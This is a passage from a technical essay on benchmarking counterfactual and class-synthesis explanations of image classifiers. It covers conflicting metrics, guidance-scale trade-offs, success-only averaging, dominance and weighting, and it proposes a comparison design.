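| CelebA-HQ, smile | 90.0% / 6.18 | 77.5% / 8.19 | 97.9% / 8.55 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | 94.6% / 3.95 | 63.5% / 5.76 | 96.2% / 6.19 |
| Driving scenes | 60.5% / 4.07 | 99.9% / 7.86 | 99.5% / 7.77 |

On both face tasks, GPT-4o rated ACE about two points higher than DiME, although DiME changed the classifier's decision more often. Two of the four criteria reward small edits, which favors ACE. The validity question also doesn't involve the classifier. For smiles, it asks whether the image changes to smiling or not smiling "in a visually convincing way", so a convincing smile would score well even if it didn't change the classifier's decision.

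The paper justifies using GPT-4o as the judge by the general reasoning ability of vision-language models and reports no comparison with human ratings. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) gives reason for caution. It had three language models judge counterfactual explanations written by other language models. All three judges' scores correlated weakly or negatively with people's, and two of the judges' scores were essentially uncorrelated with each other. Those explanations contained no images, and the judges were different models, so GPT-4o may do better on faces.

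Automatic substitutes for human participants have more support where the task is narrower. Colin and colleagues describe an automated version of the forced-choice test that replaces the participant with a measure of perceptual similarity, and its results correlate with people's. The task is only to pick the photograph that looks more like the reference images, and researchers can check the measure against thousands of human answers. They could check GPT-4o the same way, by giving it trials that people have already done and comparing its choices with theirs, including the mistakes.

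## Ranking methods when the properties conflict

Even with a reliable measure for each property, different methods may rank highest on different properties, because improving one property often worsens another. A method's scores therefore depend partly on how good it is and partly on the settings its developers chose.

### Settings that trade one property for another

The scale $s$ in classifier guidance is one such setting. Dhariwal and Nichol also varied it on an ImageNet diffusion model that receives the class label. The Inception Score in the table is high when a classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. Realism is what they call precision.

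| Guidance scale | Inception Score | Realism | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 101 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 10.94 |
| 1 | 187 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 4.59 |
| 10 | 284 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 9.11 |

Stronger guidance again makes the images more realistic but less varied, and FID, which rewards both qualities, is best at the middle setting.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain a similar effect in a related technique. Classifier-free guidance uses no separate classifier. It combines the generator's velocity with the class label, $v(x \mid c)$, and its velocity without the label, $v(x)$:

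$$v_\gamma = \gamma\, v(x \mid c) + (1-\gamma)\, v(x)$$

Pfrommer and colleagues solve a simplified case in which the images of one class form several clusters and unlabelled images form one broad cluster. When $\gamma$ is above 1, guidance pushes each cluster's distinctive features further from the overall average. It also concentrates the samples around the image that the generator would make from zero noise. For example, with clusters centred at −3 and 3 and $\gamma = 3$, the centres move to −9 and 9, and the concentration then pulls samples back towards zero. They also found both effects in large pretrained image generators. If classifier guidance behaves the same way, a strongly guided explanation both exaggerates the features of a class and shows fewer of them.

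Some changes improve realism or diversity without harming the other. At 512 by 512 pixels, generating a small image and enlarging it with a second diffusion model raised realism from 0.73 to 0.75 and recall from 0.60 to 0.64. Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance raised realism more, to 0.87 from the same baseline, but cut recall to 0.42. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that stronger guidance in Stable Diffusion usually reduces diversity, but choosing better starting noise increases diversity at every guidance strength tested. A fair ranking should reward improvements like these, not a different choice of guidance strength.

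Class synthesis without a learned generator has a similar trade-off. Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one after another while synthesising images for FlexiViT. The class score is the classifier's output for the class before the softmax. The plausibility and FID values, for which lower is better, differ from those in the paper's main comparison, so these figures are comparable only with each other.

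| Version | Class score | FID | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 211.0 | 571.7 |
| Without the mask | 5.05 | 208.1 | 617.9 |
| Also without random crops | 8.18 | 299.2 | 680.1 |
| Also without added noise | 11.7 | 324.5 | 707.3 |
| Fourier method, complete | 3.22 | 259.0 | 673.3 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 | 735.9 |

The class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7 while FID worsened from 211 to 325, almost entirely because of the missing crops and noise. Without them, an image only has to get a high score from the classifier in its exact final form, which probably allows patterns that mean nothing to people.

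The complete version of MACO beats the complete Fourier method on all three measures. When the transformations are removed from both, the Fourier method has the higher class score and the better FID. Ranking by class score alone would put this version of the Fourier method first, although its images are the least plausible in the table.

Other conflicts come from the classifier rather than from a setting. In their October 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues describe a blond-hair classifier that relies about equally on hair colour and on whether the person looks male. An edit that changes only one of these leaves the other as evidence for the original class, so it has a roughly even chance of flipping the decision. An edit that changes both flips the decision reliably but doesn't isolate a single reason for the flip.

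### Averaging only over successful images

Many measures average only over the images that changed the classifier's decision. Suppose a method attempts 100 counterfactuals and changes the decision in 4, all of them convincing. It scores 100% among its successes and 4% overall. A second method that changes the decision in 90, of which 72 are convincing, scores 80% among its successes and 72% overall. Averaging only over successes ranks the first method higher, even though that method fails on 96 of 100 images.

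This happens in published results. On the synthetic Square dataset, 58.4% of ACE's successful flips also flipped a distilled copy of the classifier, but only 1.2% of all photographs gave a flip of both. In the 2025 comparison by Bender and colleagues, multiplying the flip rate by the non-adversarial rate gives the share of all attempts that flipped both. For the CelebA smile classifier, this changes the order:

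| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| SCE | 81.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |
| DiME | 100.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| FastDiME | 100.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |

SCE drops from second place to last. On the tissue images of Camelyon17 it stays first, but its lead over FastDiME shrinks from 40 points to 6.5.

Closeness has the same problem, because a method that succeeds only on photographs near the decision boundary needs only small edits, so its successes look close to the originals. One remedy is to compare closeness only on the photographs that every method flipped, and to report the failures alongside.

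Extra attempts can inflate a score too. For each photograph, the joint rate in the October 2026 paper uses the attempt with the highest confidence in the target class. A method with an independent 50% chance of flipping the decision on each attempt would reach 75% with two attempts and 97% with five.

### Comparing methods at different flip rates

A weak edit changes little of the photograph and often fails to flip the classifier's prediction. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, ACE's edits for the age task on CelebA-HQ have an LPIPS distance of 0.045 from the originals and an FID of 9.7, compared with 0.169 and 17.8 for DiME's. But ACE flipped the prediction for only 63.5% of the images, while DiME flipped it for 94.6%. Stronger settings would probably have raised both ACE's flip rate and its distance from the originals, so we can't tell how much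 of its advantage would remain at DiME's flip rate.

Dhariwal and Nichol's results show how much matching can matter, although the models are matched on realism instead of flip rate. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, BigGAN-deep, a GAN, had a realism of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28. Their diffusion model at scale 1 had a realism of 0.82 and a recall of 0.52, which is 24 points higher. At scale 10, its realism was 0.88, about the same as BigGAN-deep's, and its recall was only 4 points higher. Its FID was then worse, at 9.11 against BigGAN-deep's 6.95.

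It is safer to run each method at many settings and compare the resulting curves. When Dhariwal and Nichol did this on smaller images, guided diffusion had the better trade-off up to a certain level of realism but couldn't exceed that level. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) plots classification accuracy against recall, because its main table gives each method only at the setting with the lowest FID. Plotting accuracy against recall suits explanations better, since accuracy measures whether an image shows the requested class.

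### Comparing methods with different generators

A method with a better generator makes better pictures, even if its search is no better at finding what the classifier uses. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that the generator's influence is hard to separate from the classifier's.

Using one generator for every method removes much of this problem. Cao and colleagues gave the same autoencoder to LeapFactual and the optimisation-based method they compared it with, and in 2025 Bender and colleagues used the same diffusion implementation for all four of their methods. This isn't always possible. DiDAE, for example, needs a generator that takes an image embedding as input, so Bender and colleagues trained one of the same size as the diffusion model used by the other methods.

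When methods use different generators, the table compares each method's generator and search together. To estimate each generator's effect, one can pass unedited photographs through it with no classifier attached and measure the FID and LPIPS of the reconstructions. A generator that blurs every photograph will worsen a method's scores regardless of the search.

### Dominance

Some comparisons need no judgement about which property matters most. Method A *dominates* method B if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. With $a_k$ and $b_k$ for their scores on property $k$, where higher is better,

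$$a_k \ge b_k \ \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad a_k > b_k \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its method had higher accuracy, lower FID and higher recall than the two methods it was compared with on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. These methods steer a generator and don't explain a classifier, but the result shows that precision, quality and diversity can improve together.

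A small difference on one measure can prevent strict dominance. On the CelebA-HQ age task, the causally guided method beats ACE on six of seven measures but loses on LPIPS by 0.0466 to 0.0448, so neither dominates the other under the definition above. A difference that small shouldn't decide the comparison, so each measure needs a tolerance based on how much scores vary between repeated runs. Adding measures also makes dominance rarer, because a weak method is more likely to score higher on at least one of them, so it is better to use one main measure per property than ten.

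The same paper treats DiME differently. DiME beats the paper's own method on split FID (26.5 against 27.8) and on the correlation difference (4.00 against 5.33), but the paper argues that these advantages don't necessarily mean better images, because DiME's COUT is negative. This amounts to letting a negative COUT override the other two metrics. Such a rule can be reasonable, but it is more convincing if the researchers state it before they see the results.

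### Weights and their effects

Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend combining several measures. If no method is best on every measure, combining the measures into one ranking requires weights. The scores in this example are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column weights precision at 50%, diversity at 10%, and image quality and generality at 20% each.

| Method (invented) | Precision | Diversity | Image quality | Generality | Equal weights | Mostly precision |
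|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 63.8 | 76.5 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 66.3 | 67.0 |

B dominates C, so C can't come first under any weights. The choice between A and B depends on the user. Equal weights, which put B first, suit an auditor looking for several hidden flaws. Someone who has to explain a single decision has little use for an image that fails to change that decision, so A ranks first for them.

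Equal weights also mean little unless the scales are comparable. LPIPS diversity runs roughly from 0 to 1, not from 0 to 100. With the diversity scores above entered as 0.30 and 0.75, averaging the columns would put A ahead of B by 56.3 to 51.4. *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) gives a similar example where rescaling one criterion changes the winner.

Averaging ranks avoids the problem of scales, but the order of two methods can then depend on a third. A and B each beat the other on two properties, so they tie. Adding C, which nobody would choose, pushes A into third place on diversity and generality, and B now wins. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes this instability in benchmarks that combine ranks. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) argues for a partial ranking, which leaves two candidates unordered when the criteria conflict.

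It is more informative to report the weight at which the ranking changes, because readers can compare it with their own priorities. On the blond-hair classifier, SCE has a joint flip rate of 96.5% and a diversity score of 22.8, while DiDAE has 58.9% and 71.8. If only these two measures count, on their published scales, SCE ranks first when precision gets more than about 57% of the weight, and DiDAE ranks first below that.

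Bender and colleagues instead rank the measures by importance, with gain first, then the look of randomly chosen images, then the other scores. Putting gain first is reasonable because gain is measured on real images, but on this classifier it also favours their new method, DiDAE.

### A comparison design

The design below is a synthesis of the evidence, not an established standard. The first step is to choose which methods to compare in the same table.

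| Family | Precision | Diversity | Image quality | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | Share of attempts that reach the target class, checked on a distilled copy | Differences between edits of one photograph | Comparison with other photographs of the target class | Distance to the original |
| Class synthesis | Share of images assigned to the class | Differences between images of one class | Comparison with photographs of the class | Not applicable |
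| Inversion | Distance between requested and achieved output | Differences between images with one output | Comparison with training images | Only when inverting a given photograph's features |

Each family of methods needs its own table. Counterfactual images contain copied pixels, which improve their FID, so their scores aren't comparable with those of images built from scratch. Fel and colleagues argue that class synthesis methods with a learned generator should also be separated from those without one, such as MACO. Methods that use the classifier's gradients can share a table with methods that use only its outputs, if the table states what access each method needs.

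Before running anything, the researchers should publish their main measure for each property and the tolerances. The comparison then has six steps:

1. **Fix the classifiers, the generator and the compute.** The classifiers should include a convolutional network, a transformer, a robust network and one with a planted feature. Every method gets the same number of attempts per case and the same tuning effort, on images kept apart from the final test. In the October 2026 comparison, every method had two attempts per photograph, but the rivals ran with their published default settings, which may not suit new data.
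2. **Include an untrained network.** In the experiment by Väth and colleagues, the images for the untrained network had an FID of 1.18, about the same as AlexNet's 1.16. Their LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.26, the lowest of all seven networks. A table of quality and closeness alone would have ranked them well.
3. **Match precision.** Run each counterfactual method at several strengths on the tuning images, and choose the setting at which, say, 80% of attempts flip both the classifier and a distilled copy. Then keep that setting for the test images. For a method that can't reach 80%, report its highest rate and add a second comparison at a level it can reach.
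4. **Generate several images per case.** Five per photograph or class would allow a diversity score. A pair in which either image failed should count as zero, so that failures can't raise the score.
5. **Report failures, spread and results for each architecture.** Show every attempt for a random sample of cases, as Bender and colleagues did for sixteen photographs.
6. **Remove the dominated methods.** For the rest, report the weights at which the winner changes.

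Spread matters more than most tables show. Väth and colleagues report a flip rate of 45% for SimCLR with a standard deviation of 29 points between source classes, so the method worked well for some classes and hardly at all for others. On Square, SCE's diversity over four runs was 73.3 with a standard deviation of 42.4, which is what three runs scoring about 98 and one scoring zero would give. DiDAE's 66.1 ± 38.3 fits the same pattern, so SCE's seven-point lead is not meaningful.

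Fast methods can generate the images in a manageable time. With 300 photographs, five classifiers and five images each, every setting requires 7,500 images. At the average speed of Väth and colleagues' experiment on four A100 processors, this would take about four hours, although they left out diversity because repeated runs would have taken too long. At SCE's speed of about 0.02 images per second on one A100, it would take more than four days, so a slow method may have to run on fewer photographs.

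Some adversarial patterns will also fool the distilled copy, and the classifier with the planted feature partially checks for these. If a method reaches the required flip rate on that classifier but its images rarely change the planted feature, its precision score is probably misleading on the other classifiers too.
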